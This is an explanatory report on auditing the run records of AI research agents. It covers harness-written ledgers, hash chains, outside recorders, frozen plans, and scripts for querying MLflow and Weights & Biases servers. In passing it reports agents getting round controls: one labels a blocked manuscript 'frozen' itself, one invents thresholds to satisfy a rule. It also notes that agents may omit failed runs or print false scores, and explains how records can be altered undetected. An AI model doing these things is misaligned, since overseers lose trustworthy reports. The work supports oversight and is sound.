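Close reading can catch many errors that are visible in a paper's text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

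Run records are most useful for finding omissions, such as configurations that an agent tried but never reported, because a paper that leaves them out may still contain only true sentences. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, so the 71 catches don't show that the best system could tell sound papers from flawed ones.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement in the three studies came from the files themselves, because a reviewer with a folder of code usually also spends longer on the paper and follows more detailed instructions. The journal's editor read three submissions closely, while its referees produced reviews for a few cents each. In ResearchArena, the instructions required reviewers to compare the paper with the files line by line. Luo and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of access to the files, because they used the same model and rules in both conditions,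 but they tested only one auditor.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a stricter design. The researchers corrupt some claims in agents' reports and ask an auditor to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. They vary which record of the research the auditor receives, while keeping the auditor, its reasoning effort and its tools the same. In a control condition, the auditor sees the same corrupted reports without any record. The researchers also remove corruptions that are too obvious, because an auditor could catch those from the report alone and the record would then appear to add nothing.

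The evidence about human reviewers is even thinner. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that people in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and that training helped little. Because those trials tested manuscript review, they don't show how much logs and code would help. In ResearchArena, the researchers inspected the files by hand, but unlike an ordinary referee, they had already read the automated reviews and knew what kinds of problem they were looking for.

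*DiscoveryAgent* also includes a study of eight human reviewers. Four received an agent-generated paper and its code, and the other four could also question an AI agent that helped them audit the work. Both groups had the code, so the comparison measures how much the assistant helped. With four people per group, only a very large difference would be convincing. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a broader experiment comparing ordinary manuscript review, human evaluation of the code and data, and review that starts from a prepared package of code and evidence. The experiment would measure whether reviewers can identify what the code supports, which matters more here than whether they agree on accepting the paper.

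Human reviewers might leave much of the code unread. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for checking the code, and one thought they had outdone the human reviewers only in this respect. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often human referees read code. But a referee could not trace 2,000 numbers through an unsorted folder in an afternoon, and would depend heavily on how well the agent had organised its records.

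## What must a run ledger contain, and who should write it?

An agent that keeps its own records decides what goes into them, and failed runs are the easiest thing to leave out. This can happen by accident, because a script that saves its results only at the end saves nothing if it crashes. The reader then finds only successful runs and can't tell how many attempts the agent made.

In Autoresearch, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits one training script and keeps the edits that improve the score. gu-log's *How Karpathy's Autoresearch Actually Works* (2026) explains that Git stores the winning versions, while a separate results file holds the full history. The agent's instructions require it to log crashes in that file, but Git doesn't track the file. If the agent forgets to log a crash or later deletes the entry, a reader has no earlier version to compare.

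### Taking the ledger away from the agent

Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, had a separate program write the ledger. Wong's system is a harness, the software around a language model that runs its code and gives it tools. The *manager*, usually a language model, proposes a change to an experiment, and the *worker* edits the code and runs it. The *control plane*, a program with fixed rules, does everything else and is the only part that writes to the ledger.

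In one of Wong's tasks, the agent tunes a neural network that separates faint detector signals from noise. The score is the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random signal above a random piece of noise. One trial goes as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The manager suggests one change, such as a lower learning rate, and gives a reason.
2. **Scope check.** The control plane compares the files the change touches with a list of permitted files. Here the list contains only the training script. If the change touches the data or the way the data is split, the trial ends before any training.
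3. **Pending guard.** The control plane writes a small file that marks the trial as open.
4. **Execution.** The worker runs the training script and saves its output in a log.
5. **Metric parsing.** The control plane reads the AUC from the log.
6. **Decision.** It keeps the change if the AUC beats the best so far and discards it if not. If there is no usable result, it marks the trial as failed.
7. **Entry.** It appends one entry to the ledger, deletes the guard file and allows the next trial to open.

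In a 20-trial campaign on this task, the control plane kept four changes, discarded five and marked 11 as failed because they were impossible or would have changed nothing. The best AUC rose from 0.7747 to 0.7827. Wong doesn't present this as a real improvement, since the unchanged script scored between 0.771 and 0.811 with different seeds. "Kept" therefore means only that one run scored higher than the runs before it.

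The central rule is that every trial must end with exactly one final entry (kept, discarded or failed) before another can open. If the computer runs out of memory during training and kills the whole process, the control plane never reaches step 7, and the guard file stays on the disk. When someone next starts the campaign, the control plane finds the file and stops. The operator inspects the file and runs a recovery tool, which appends a "failed" entry with the operator's reason and then deletes the file.

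This works because the control plane writes the guard before the risky step. Wong's worked example puts the guard after the scope check, while the pseudocode puts it before the proposal. The pseudocode's order is safer because it also covers a crash while the manager is still writing the proposal.

Recording an action only before it runs has the opposite problem, because the ledger can list an action that never ran. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) notes this problem in software that approves agents' actions. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) avoided both problems by logging every call to a language model both before and after the call.

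Wong argues that the rule holds in every experiment because of how the code works. One of the 60 ledgers shows why a reader should still check. It has no entry for its first trial and two for its second. The recovery tool wrote one after a crash, and the control plane wrote the other when it reran the trial. The ledger has 30 entries for 30 trials, so counting the entries would not have revealed the problem. Wong reports the irregularity and includes both entries in the totals.

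### What an entry should contain

Wong sets five requirements for a ledger that outsiders can audit:

- The agent cannot change protected data, benchmark or evaluation files.
- Every attempt has an entry, including invalid proposals and crashes.
- Fixed rules, and not the agent, decide which results to accept.
- Each entry leads to the code change, configuration, run, metric and decision behind it.
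- A reader can recompute the overall figures from the ledger without training anything again.

The entries contain these main fields:

| Field | What it holds | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial ID, campaign ID and trial number | Which trial this is, out of a fixed number | Look for gaps and duplicates |
| Proposal and reason | What the manager suggested before the run | Compare the intention with the code change |
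| Code change and its hash | The location and fingerprint of the edit | Confirm that the file is still the original |
| Log location | Where the run's output is | Look up the score at its source |
| Metrics | The scores the control plane read | Recalculate averages and the best result |
| Decision | Kept, discarded or failed | Count all attempts, whatever their outcome |
| Failure category | For example a forbidden edit, a crash or an invalid setting | Separate broken runs from disappointing ones |
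| Code-state hash | A fingerprint of the editable files just before the run | Check that compared runs started from the same code |
| Evidence IDs | IDs for the proposal, code change, run, metric and decision | Follow the links between them |

Wong reports that all 1,445 trials in the study had complete provenance. This shows that the harness filled in the fields, but not that the evidence they refer to exists. The harness creates all five evidence IDs from the trial ID, so even a trial that ended before training has an ID for its metric.

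Wong released the ledgers but not the logs and code changes, which stayed on the computers that ran the experiments. A reader can recount the decisions but can't compare a score with the log it came from. The ledgers' main fields include a hash for the code change but only a location for the log, so someone could alter the log without creating a mismatch with the ledger. Fujimura handled this better by having the agent keep a list of hashes for its files.

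An entry should also record the settings the run actually used. In some of Wong's campaigns on the detector task, the harness ran the training script in a fast mode that took the batch size and several other settings from outside the script. Agents kept editing the batch size in the script, which had no effect. Someone who read only the proposals and scores might conclude that batch size makes no difference on this task, when the batch size in use had never changed. Random seeds, data versions, and start and end times belong in the entry for the same reason.

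An entry's reliability also depends on where its score comes from. In the detector task, the control plane reads the AUC from the output of the training script, and that script is the one file the worker may edit. Wong's agents mostly changed one named setting at a time, so they had little opportunity to interfere with the score. An agent with more freedom could make the script print any score, and the control plane would record it.

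### What the ledgers revealed in 1,445 trials

Wong's six tasks ranged from a simple classifier on artificial data to training a small language model. Across all six, the control plane kept 236 changes, discarded 662 and marked 547 trials as failed, so someone who saw only the improvements would have seen about one trial in six.

The worst failures came in the language-model task, which Wong adapted from Karpathy's project. Some managers saw a summary of earlier trials and others did not. All 120 trials without the summary failed because the training program stopped with an error. With the summary, the control plane kept 14 of 120 changes. Wong doesn't conclude from this that agents need a memory of earlier attempts, because one of the four campaigns with the summary also failed completely, and the hashes don't establish that all the campaigns started from the same code. The ledgers recorded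 the failures without enough information to explain them.

Hashes were more useful in a larger comparison on the detector task. Wong ran 15 campaigns, testing three kinds of memory with five seeds each. Every campaign was supposed to start from the same training script, but the code-state hashes showed that the reset had failed. For two of the seeds, the campaigns had started from a modified script. For the other three, each kind of memory had started from a different script, so any advantage for one kind could have come from a better starting script.

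Wong ran all 15 campaigns again. This time their first entries had the same hash, which matched the script in a dated Git commit. A reader needs both facts, because campaigns can share the wrong starting point. In the new runs, the average best AUC was 0.899 without memory and about 0.94 with either form of memory.

The hashes also undermined an earlier result. Wong had predicted how the kinds of memory would rank by how often agents repeated bad proposals, and one of three small experiments produced that ranking. But in that experiment, the best-performing condition had started from the final script of the condition before it.

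The scripts for the larger rerun deleted the 15 original ledgers. These scripts ran outside the control plane, so it could not stop them. The ledgers were "append-only" only in the sense that one program would add to them without changing or deleting entries. Anyone with access to the disk could still erase everything. Readers know about the deletion only because Wong mentions it.

### Why 43 missing trials out of 50 is not a typical loss

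Wong also compared the harness with a version that recorded only valid trials. On a task of predicting the response to a bank's marketing, this version ran 20 trials and recorded seven. On the language-model task it ran 30, all of which failed, and recorded none. A reader of that empty ledger could not tell whether the campaign had run. Altogether, this version omitted 43 of its 50 trials, while the full harness recorded all 50 in matching campaigns.

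The figure of 43 follows from the design. Wong switched off the recording of failures, so the number of missing entries had to equal the number of failures counted in a separate log. Wong also chose the two tasks to cover very different failure rates. If the same version had run all 1,445 trials at the overall failure rate Wong observed, it would have lost 38% of them instead of 86%.

The comparison also doesn't measure how often agents leave out failures when they choose what to record. A program with one function disabled drops every failure and nothing else, but an agent might record most crashes and omit a valid run with an embarrassing score. The experiment illustrates what a reader loses when failures go unrecorded, and Wong presents it that way. Wong also hasn't tested whether people find errors faster with complete ledgers.

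### How a hash chain protects old entries

A *hash chain* makes it harder to alter a ledger unnoticed. Each entry has a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and || joins the two pieces end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

In a toy version that can be calculated by hand, let H be the remainder after division by 97, and let h₀ be 00. The ledger records a run with 83.5% accuracy, a crash, and a run with 84.1% accuracy, written as 835, 000 and 841. Later, someone changes the first score to 84.5%.

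| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00835 ÷ 97 | 59 | 00845 ÷ 97 | 69 |
| 2 | 59000 ÷ 97 | 24 | 69000 ÷ 97 | 33 |
| 3 | 24841 ÷ 97 | 09 | 33841 ÷ 97 | 85 |

If the person changes only the score, the file still lists 59 as the first hash, but a reader who repeats the calculation gets 69. The reader can also detect if the crash is removed, because the third entry would then follow the first and its hash would have to be 89, not 09. Real ledgers use functions such as SHA-256, which have so many possible outputs that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same hash.

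The chain has serious gaps, however. The person could change the score and then recompute all three hashes. The new chain of 69, 33 and 85 is internally consistent, so a reader who has only the file will find nothing wrong. *AutoResearch* (2026), a paper about a different system from Karpathy's, notes that anyone with full write access can do this unless there is an external signature. Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If the person deletes the third entry, the chain ends at 24 and the remaining hashes are still correct.

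An outside copy of the latest hash closes these two gaps. If the researcher had sent 09 to a timestamping service, the service would have signed the hash together with the time. The rewritten chain ends in 85 and the shortened one in 24, so neither would match the signed hash. Publishing the hash in a public Git repository can also work. A private repository offers much less protection, because its owner can rewrite the history and choose the dates. The same limit applies to plans kept in Git. Without an outside commit, the ledger of claims in *VeriLoop* (2026) can't establish that a claim came before its run.

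| What someone did | Chain alone | Chain whose last hash was published before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an old entry but left the hashes | Detectable | Detectable |
| Removed an entry from the middle | Detectable | Detectable |
| Cut off the newest entries | Not detectable | Detectable if the published hash covered them |
| Changed an entry and recomputed all later hashes | Not detectable | Detectable if the published hash covered it |
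| Wrote a false entry in the first place | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Never recorded a run | Not detectable | Not detectable |

Wong's release shows how much the publication date matters. The released ledgers are identical to copies in an archive that Wong committed to the project's repository on 25 May 2026, three days after the last experiments. If the repository was public at the time, readers can rule out changes after that date. But the archive was made too late to include the 15 deleted ledgers, because the campaigns that replaced them ran on 21 May.

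A dishonest researcher could also keep several chains, timestamp each one and reveal only the best. A shared public log, like those the web already uses for the certificates that identify websites, makes this harder. According to *Right to History* (2026), anyone can check that a certificate log has not split into conflicting versions, and one design needs only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

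None of these methods makes a false entry true or reveals a run that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of the second point. If an agent leaves out an action, neither the signed entries nor their published hash changes, so an auditor sees the same evidence as if the action had never happened. The design goals in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly exclude completeness for this reason. The system protects the events that reach it but can't guarantee that every event will.

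### A second record from outside the harness

To find omissions, a reader needs a record that someone else wrote. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, looked for one in 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that outsiders could check, and the other three kept an append-only log.

The researchers then added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made aider falsify its records as it ran. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

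A harness can also leave events out of its records without anyone interfering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls. It had rejected messages that contained several calls at once or an argument it didn't accept. It recorded neither the messages nor the rejections, so the remaining records looked complete.

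Dai and colleagues found these gaps because a separate process recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. They compared this outside record with the harness's own. Anything only in the outside record was an omission by the harness, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or an alteration. In one set of runs, with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a similar test, the best AI reader given only the harness's record caught about half of the planted alterations.

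These results come from tasks of at most seven minutes, mostly in programming, so they don't establish how well the method would work for research that takes days. For a run's final output, the outside process has only the exit code, which indicates whether the program ended normally, so a training script that printed a false accuracy and then ended normally would not stand out.

Someone also has to run the outside process, and if the same laboratory controls it, the laboratory could rewrite both records. Dai and colleagues addressed this for calls to the language model by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls, which matched exactly. A laboratory that trains models on a shared cluster might ask the cluster's administrators for a list of its jobs. That list wouldn't contain the scores, but it would show whether the laboratory had run 12 training jobs or 36.

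Wong's control plane solves part of this problem because the agent can't choose which trials to record. This matters most to a reader who is worried that the agent is careless or overconfident. But one person runs the agent, the control plane and the disk, so a reader who doubts that person needs evidence from another source.

Serial numbers can make some omissions easier to detect. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which independent recorders number every event on each channel they monitor, so a missing event leaves a gap in the sequence. The recorder has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbers its own runs can omit one and still number the rest consecutively. Events outside the monitored channels aren't numbered, so omitting them leaves no gap.

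### Fixing the plan before the results

A complete list of runs doesn't show whether the agent changed its standard of success after seeing the scores. To prevent such a change, some systems record the plan first and make it hard to replace.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes such a system for testing trading rules proposed by a language model. Before the first test, the system hashes the data periods, assumed trading costs, maximum number of trials and criteria for success. Any change to them starts a new campaign. The ledger is a hash chain that includes every refusal and crash, so readers can see how many ideas the model tried before one succeeded.

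Each promising rule must pass tests on two periods of data before the system opens a third, which it can do only once. The system writes a receipt before opening the third period, so even a crash uses up the attempt. One rule had Sharpe ratios (a measure of return relative to risk) of 2.94 and 3.34 in the first two periods, which would be excellent. In the third period the ratio was 0.26, and the system rejected the rule, which might otherwise have gone into the report as a discovery.

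The same case exposed a weakness in the records. The system had saved the frozen plan in a temporary folder, and the file was gone by the final test. Zhang reconstructed the plan and, before opening the last period, confirmed that the reconstruction reproduced an earlier result to six decimal places. The system now stores the plan with the ledger, since a hash can be used to check that a plan is the original but not to recover a lost one.

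An agent may also try to get around a freeze. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the IdeaHorizon Team, describes a platform that won't start an experiment without a frozen plan. In one project, an agent tried to freeze a manuscript whose reviewer had asked for revisions. When the platform blocked the freeze, the agent saved the manuscript again, labelled it "frozen" itself, and recorded why. Now only the platform's freezing function can add that label.

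A frozen list of planned runs also helps a reader find omissions. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, an interrupted experiment could continue only if its log exactly matched the beginning of the plan, so a missing run would show up before the experiment was over. A comparison with the plan would also have revealed the four runs that an agent in *Into the Unknown* never started.

Other systems check each record before later stages can use it. In *From Trajectories to Evidence*, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that adapt published methods to a recommendation system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. A run counts as valid only if the code makes the intended change, the run finishes, the comparison follows the protocol and the adaptation preserves the published method's main idea. The system keeps invalid runs for diagnosis but doesn't allow claims based on them.

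The system then sorts the findings from valid runs into changes worth reusing, warnings about what fails, and findings to withhold because the evidence is too weak. Considering all valid rounds helps because in 22 of 30 adaptations, the last valid round was worse than an earlier one, so a record of only the final state would have missed the best result. However, the same language model does the work and many of the checks, so it may repeat its own mistakes even though the checks happen in separate conversations.

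### Do strict ledgers get in the way of research?

Much research can't be done as a series of small changes judged by one score. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-ended research often has no single objective that everyone trusts. Sometimes the most useful discovery is that the score was measuring the wrong thing, and a control plane that keeps every change that raises the score can't detect that.

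Strict rules can also leave an agent with nothing useful to do. In one of Wong's campaigns, 24 of 30 trials failed because the agent had used up the permitted changes. Zhang accepts a similar limit. The trading system can test only ideas that fit its small vocabulary until someone extends the code.

Agents may also learn to follow the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. An earlier version of the IdeaHorizon platform required every hypothesis to have a numerical threshold. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the agent made up thresholds: a 30-year gap would weaken the hypothesis and a 20-year gap would refute it. The plan was then frozen with these precise but meaningless numbers. The team also removed a layer of automatic checks that stopped any run that failed them, after finding that 76 of 87 recorded failures were never corrected.

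These are good reasons to be careful about what a harness forbids, but weaker reasons to leave runs out of the ledger. A program can record every job an agent starts without limiting the agent to one file or one score. Dai and colleagues did this with an outside process while the harnesses worked as usual. Agents can also change a plan if the old version is kept. The IdeaHorizon platform lets agents amend a frozen plan if they give a reason, and treats exploratory runs as a source of new hypotheses but not as confirmation of them.

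A more practical objection is that complete records are tedious to read. *Research Ledger Lite*, a small open-source project, condenses them into seven kinds of event, such as claims, experiments, decisions and failures. Each event must point to something a reader can inspect, such as a file or a commit. Its developers used it to reduce 733 raw events from one agent's project to 38.

This makes the research much easier to follow, but the other 695 events included retries. If an agent ran an experiment five times and kept the fifth result, an auditor needs to see those retries. A short ledger is a useful guide to the complete list of runs if the complete list still exists and the agent didn't choose what went into it.

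## How does a reader check results with read-only access to a tracking server?

If the agent's code reported every run to a tracking server, a reader can get the complete list of runs there, including those a condensed ledger leaves out. The main difficulty in re-querying a server, or comparing its records with the paper, is that servers return incomplete results. By default, MLflow omits deleted runs, and Weights & Biases (W&B) returns only a sample of a long metric history.

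### What the server stores for each run

In MLflow, every run belongs to an *experiment*, which is a named group of runs. MLflow's *REST API* describes three kinds of data that a script can attach to a run:

- *Parameters* are settings, such as the learning rate. Once a script has logged a parameter, the server rejects any attempt to change it.
- *Metrics* are measured numbers, such as accuracy. Logging a metric again adds a new value, with its own timestamp and step (the point in training it refers to), and leaves the old values in place.
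- *Tags* are labels, which anyone with permission to edit the run can change or delete, even after it ends.

MLflow stores the Git commit of the code in a tag, so the link between a run and its code is easy to alter later. A metric can also include the name and hash of the dataset it came from. If the script supplies these details, they could help a reader tell test accuracy from training accuracy.

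The run record also has a name, a status, and start and end times. Databricks, which offers a hosted version of MLflow, lists the possible statuses as running, scheduled, finished, failed and killed. A separate field marks the run as active or deleted, so a deleted run keeps its status. The record stores the location of artifacts but not the files themselves, so a reader who can see the record may be unable to open them.

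W&B stores similar information under different names. According to Weights & Biases' *Run*, a run's settings are in its *config* and its logged values are in its *history*. The *summary* normally has one value per metric, which the website shows in its table of runs. W&B also records who created the run. It lists only the input artifacts that the script declared, so a dataset that the script read straight from disk won't appear there.

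A run marked "finished" in Weights & Biases (W&B) may not have completed its planned work. According to W&B, the status means only that the program ended normally or marked the run as finished. A training job that stopped after 10 of its 100 planned epochs could have this status. "Crashed" means that the run stopped sending signals, perhaps because the machine went down, and "failed" means that the program ended with an error.

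### Ways to let a reader in

The simplest arrangement is a *public* project on Weights & Biases. Anyone can view it, but only the owner's team can add runs. In an *open* project, anyone can add runs too, so a reader would have to work out which ones were the agent's. The other two visibility settings limit access to the team or to invited team members.

Some organisations switch off public projects. Weights & Biases suggests sharing a view-only report instead, but the owner chooses what the report shows, so it can't replace the list of runs.

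In MLflow, an administrator can create an account for the reader and give it read permission. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* includes an example of a reviewer who can read every experiment and its runs but not the traces, which record the steps of an AI application, such as its calls to a language model. This setting requires version 3.17 or later. Withholding the traces protects private prompts, but the traces may be the only record of what an agent did between runs.

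By default, a new account on an MLflow server can read every experiment, including those unrelated to the paper. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, any user can also create an experiment and automatically gets full control over it. A reader with this default access can't alter the agent's runs but can add records to the server.

A token lets a script log in without a password. A W&B key gives the script all its owner's rights, so sharing a personal key also shares the right to delete runs. Databricks' *Search Runs* lists a permission scope called "mlflow" for searching runs. That name doesn't show whether the scope is limited to reading, so it would be safer to issue the token to an account that has only read permission.

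Software flaws can also give readers more access than the owner intended. NVD's *CVE-2025-15381 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let MLflow users without permission for an experiment read its traces and add assessments to them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3198* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that any logged-in user of MLflow 3.9.0 could list the stored credentials for AI services. Before giving readers access, an owner should therefore update the server and change the default administrator password, which is in the public documentation. A separate server with only the relevant experiments would be even safer.

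| Access | What the reader gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public project | Live records, without asking anyone | The owner can edit the records or close the project |
| Viewer account | Live records behind a login | The reader may not know about experiments the account can't see |
| Restricted token | The same records, for use in scripts | The token may allow more than reading |
| Database export | A copy that the reader can search freely | Whoever made the export could have left runs out |
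| Frozen snapshot | An export with a published hash, which stays the same for every reader | It doesn't include later runs or corrections |

Live access and a snapshot work best together. If the owner publishes a snapshot when submitting the paper, a reader can later compare it with the live server and see what has changed.

### What the owner can still change

Read-only access prevents a reader from damaging the records or planting evidence in them. It puts no limits on the owner, who can change much of what the reader sees. The two trackers differ in what they allow through their ordinary functions:

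| Record | MLflow | W&B |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The owner can't change a logged parameter | The owner can change the config of a finished run |
| Logged metric values | The owner can add values but not overwrite them | The owner can cut off the history at an earlier step and log new values |
| Value displayed for the run | A newer logged value replaces it on display | The owner can overwrite the summary |
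| Name and tags | Editable | Editable |
| Deleted runs | The server marks them as deleted, and the owner can restore them | The owner can restore them for seven days |

Suppose an MLflow run ended with an accuracy of 83.2%, and the owner later logs 84.1% with a newer timestamp. A normal request for the run returns only the 84.1%, but the metric's full history contains both values. In W&B, the owner could overwrite the run's summary value. W&B's *Log summary metrics* warns that "the previous value is lost", although the history still contains the values that the training script logged. W&B's *Export data* includes an example that sets the accuracy of a finished run to 0.9. An owner may change a result for an honest reason, such as correcting a scoring mistake, but a reader who looks only at the table of runs won't know that it changed.

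Deletion is harder to detect. According to Weights & Biases' *Delete runs*, nobody can reuse the ID of a deleted run, but the IDs are random by default, so a missing one leaves no gap. The names that W&B generates, such as "jolly-haze-4", end in a number, and a jump in those numbers may be a clue, though a weak one because people can choose their own names.

An owner who runs an MLflow server also controls its database and could edit it directly. A reader could detect such an edit only with an outside record, such as a hash published earlier.

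### Querying the 36 runs

A reader can re-query a server in seven steps:

1. Ask the owner which experiments or projects contain the work, and write down the date and time of the query.
2. List every run in them, including failed and deleted runs.
3. Find the runs behind each table in the paper by their IDs.
4. Fetch the full history of each metric that the paper reports.
5. Recalculate the averages and any other combined figures.
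6. Compare the commits, settings and times with the paper's text.
7. Save the query and its raw output, and compute a hash of the output.

The invented paper from the first section, with its server of 36 runs, is small enough to work through in full. Suppose that the server runs MLflow, the experiment has the ID 12, and the paper lists the IDs of the six runs it uses. The agent logged accuracy after every epoch. It also tidied up by deleting the three runs that crashed. This Python script lists the runs, fetches their histories and saves everything:

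```python
import json, os, requests

API = os.environ["MLFLOW_TRACKING_URI"] + "/api/2.0/mlflow"
LOGIN = (os.environ["MLFLOW_TRACKING_USERNAME"],
         os.environ["MLFLOW_TRACKING_PASSWORD"])

runs, token = [], None
while True:
    query = {"experiment_ids": ["12"], "run_view_type": "ALL",
             "max_results": 1000}
    if token:
        query["page_token"] = token
    reply = requests.post(API + "/runs/search", json=query, auth=LOGIN)
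    reply.raise_for_status()
    page = reply.json()
    runs += page.get("runs", [])
    token = page.get("next_page_token")
    if not token:
        break

for run in runs:
    reply = requests.get(API + "/metrics/get-history", auth=LOGIN,
                         params={"run_id": run["info"]["run_id"],
                                 "metric_key": "accuracy"})
    reply.raise_for_status()
    run["history"] = reply.json().get("metrics", [])

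with open("runs.json", "w") as file:
    json.dump(runs, file, indent=1)
```

The setting `"ALL"` matters here. Without it, the server would return 33 runs, and nothing in the reply would suggest that three more existed.

The next part groups the finished runs by their settings, ignoring the seed, and averages the last accuracy of each run:

```python
from collections import defaultdict
from statistics import mean

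groups = defaultdict(list)
for run in runs:
    if run["info"]["status"] == "FINISHED":
        settings = {p["key"]: p["value"] for p in run["data"]["params"]}
        settings.pop("seed", None)
        last = max(run["history"], key=lambda point: int(point.get("step", 0)))
        groups[tuple(sorted(settings.items()))].append(last["value"])

for settings, scores in groups.items():
    print(len(scores), round(mean(scores), 1), sorted(scores), settings)
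```

It prints 11 lines, one for the baseline and one for each of the ten configurations of the new method. With the deleted runs added, the results are:

| Group | Runs | Final accuracy (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, configuration in the paper | 3 | 83.5, 84.1, 84.7 | 84.1 |
| Baseline | 3 | 82.3, 82.9, 83.5 | 82.9 |
| New method, nine other configurations | 27 | Not in the paper | 82.6 to 83.8 |
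| Failed and deleted | 3 | None | None |

Both averages match the paper. The reader should also confirm that the six IDs in the paper belong to the first two groups, since a search for the value 83.5 alone would find a run in each group.

The query also shows that the agent tried nine other configurations, which the paper doesn't mention. The paper reports the configuration with the highest average, so some of its 1.2-point lead over the baseline may be luck. Trying ten configurations is normal research practice, but the paper should have mentioned the other nine.

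Grouping by settings is safer than grouping by run name, since the agent chose the names and can change them. But if the script logs something unique to each run as a parameter, such as an output folder, every run forms its own group, and the reader has to exclude that parameter as well as the seed.

For step 6, the saved file already contains the tags, parameters and times. The reader can check that all six runs used the same commit and differed only in the method and the seed. If the paper describes 50 epochs of training, each history should have 50 values. A baseline with only 25 would be a serious problem, because the comparison would then favour the new method. The reader can also compare the start times with the date of the first draft. A run that began after the draft already contained its result needs an explanation.

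On W&B, a shorter script produces a similar list:

```python
import wandb

for run in wandb.Api().runs("some-lab/some-project", order="+created_at"):
    rows = list(run.scan_history(keys=["accuracy"]))
    print(run.id, run.state, run.config,
          rows[-1]["accuracy"] if rows else None)
```

The run list would probably show only 33 of the 36 runs. Weights & Biases' *Runs* describes no option for including deleted runs in the list. The owner can restore them through the website, but only within a week of deletion, according to Weights & Biases' *How can I recover deleted runs?*. An auditor who starts a month later has to rely on the owner's word or an earlier export.

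### How a query can miss runs

An MLflow search also returns only 1,000 runs unless the reader asks for more or requests the next page, so a larger project would need the loop in the script. MLflow hides deleted experiments by default, and deleting an experiment marks all of its runs as deleted, so a reader should first list the experiments, including deleted ones. Even then, the server leaves out any experiment that the reader's account can't read, without showing an error message.

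Search filters can exclude failed runs by accident. For example, a search for runs with accuracy above zero omits any run that crashed before logging its accuracy. Fetching all the runs and filtering them afterwards is safer.

Downloading a table from the website is riskier than using the API because the file may leave out runs. Microsoft's *View training results with MLflow runs* says that the file contains at most 100 runs in the hosted version of MLflow it describes.

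W&B's Python library fetches 50 runs at a time and requests the next 50 automatically as a script goes through the list. W&B's documentation is inconsistent about the default order, which matters to a reader who stops early. The order is newest first according to the export guide, but oldest first according to the reference page for listing runs. The script above specifies the order, so it doesn't depend on the default.

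### How a query can return the wrong value

One run can have several defensible "accuracies". Suppose a run logs 80.2, 83.9, 85.0 and 84.1 over four epochs. The last value is 84.1, the best is 85.0 and the mean is 83.3. The run's summary in Weights & Biases (W&B) holds the last value by default, but the script can tell it to hold the minimum, maximum, mean or best value instead. A person can also set it by hand to the best accuracy, as W&B's *What is the difference between .log() and .summary?* points out. If a paper took the best epoch for its new method and the last epoch for its baseline, the new method could look better even if the two were equally good. A reader could detect this by comparing the reported numbers with the full histories of both runs.

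To get a run's full history from W&B, a reader needs the `scan_history` command, which returns every logged point. The ordinary `history` command returns a sample of 500 points. For a run with 10,000 logged steps, that is one in 20, so the sample could miss a brief collapse in accuracy or the peak that the paper reports. However, if a reader requests two metrics together, `scan_history` returns only the steps at which the script logged both. If a script logs its loss at every step and its accuracy once per epoch, the reader gets only the few loss values that coincide with an accuracy value, so it is better to fetch one metric at a time.

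Spreadsheet exports from Weights & Biases (W&B) can also leave out part of a run's history. W&B recommends downloading the complete history in Parquet, a file format for large tables. By default, one of the download commands stops with an error if part of the history isn't yet available in Parquet, and an auditor should leave this check on.

In W&B, someone can rename a metric's column in the table of runs, but the charts still use the original name. A reader who searches the run's history for the new name may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the agent never logged the metric. To avoid this mistake, the reader can check the run's list of history keys, which gives the names that the script used.

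A single run record can also cover more than one continuous period of training. Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, from a research institute at Harvard, describes three ways to go on from an existing run:

- *Resuming* continues the run under the same ID, which is normal after an interruption.
- *Forking* starts a new run from a chosen step and leaves the original alone.
- *Rewinding* returns to an earlier step and replaces what came after it.

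Rewinding matters most to an auditor because it can hide a failure. If training collapses at epoch 30, an agent can rewind to epoch 25, change a setting and continue. According to Weights & Biases (W&B), the server then cuts the history at the rewind point and recalculates the summary from the new values. The chart may show a smooth curve with no sign of the collapse. W&B says it archives the original run and links to it in the "Forked From" field on the run's overview page. Rewinding is still a preview feature and isn't yet available to people who host W&B themselves.

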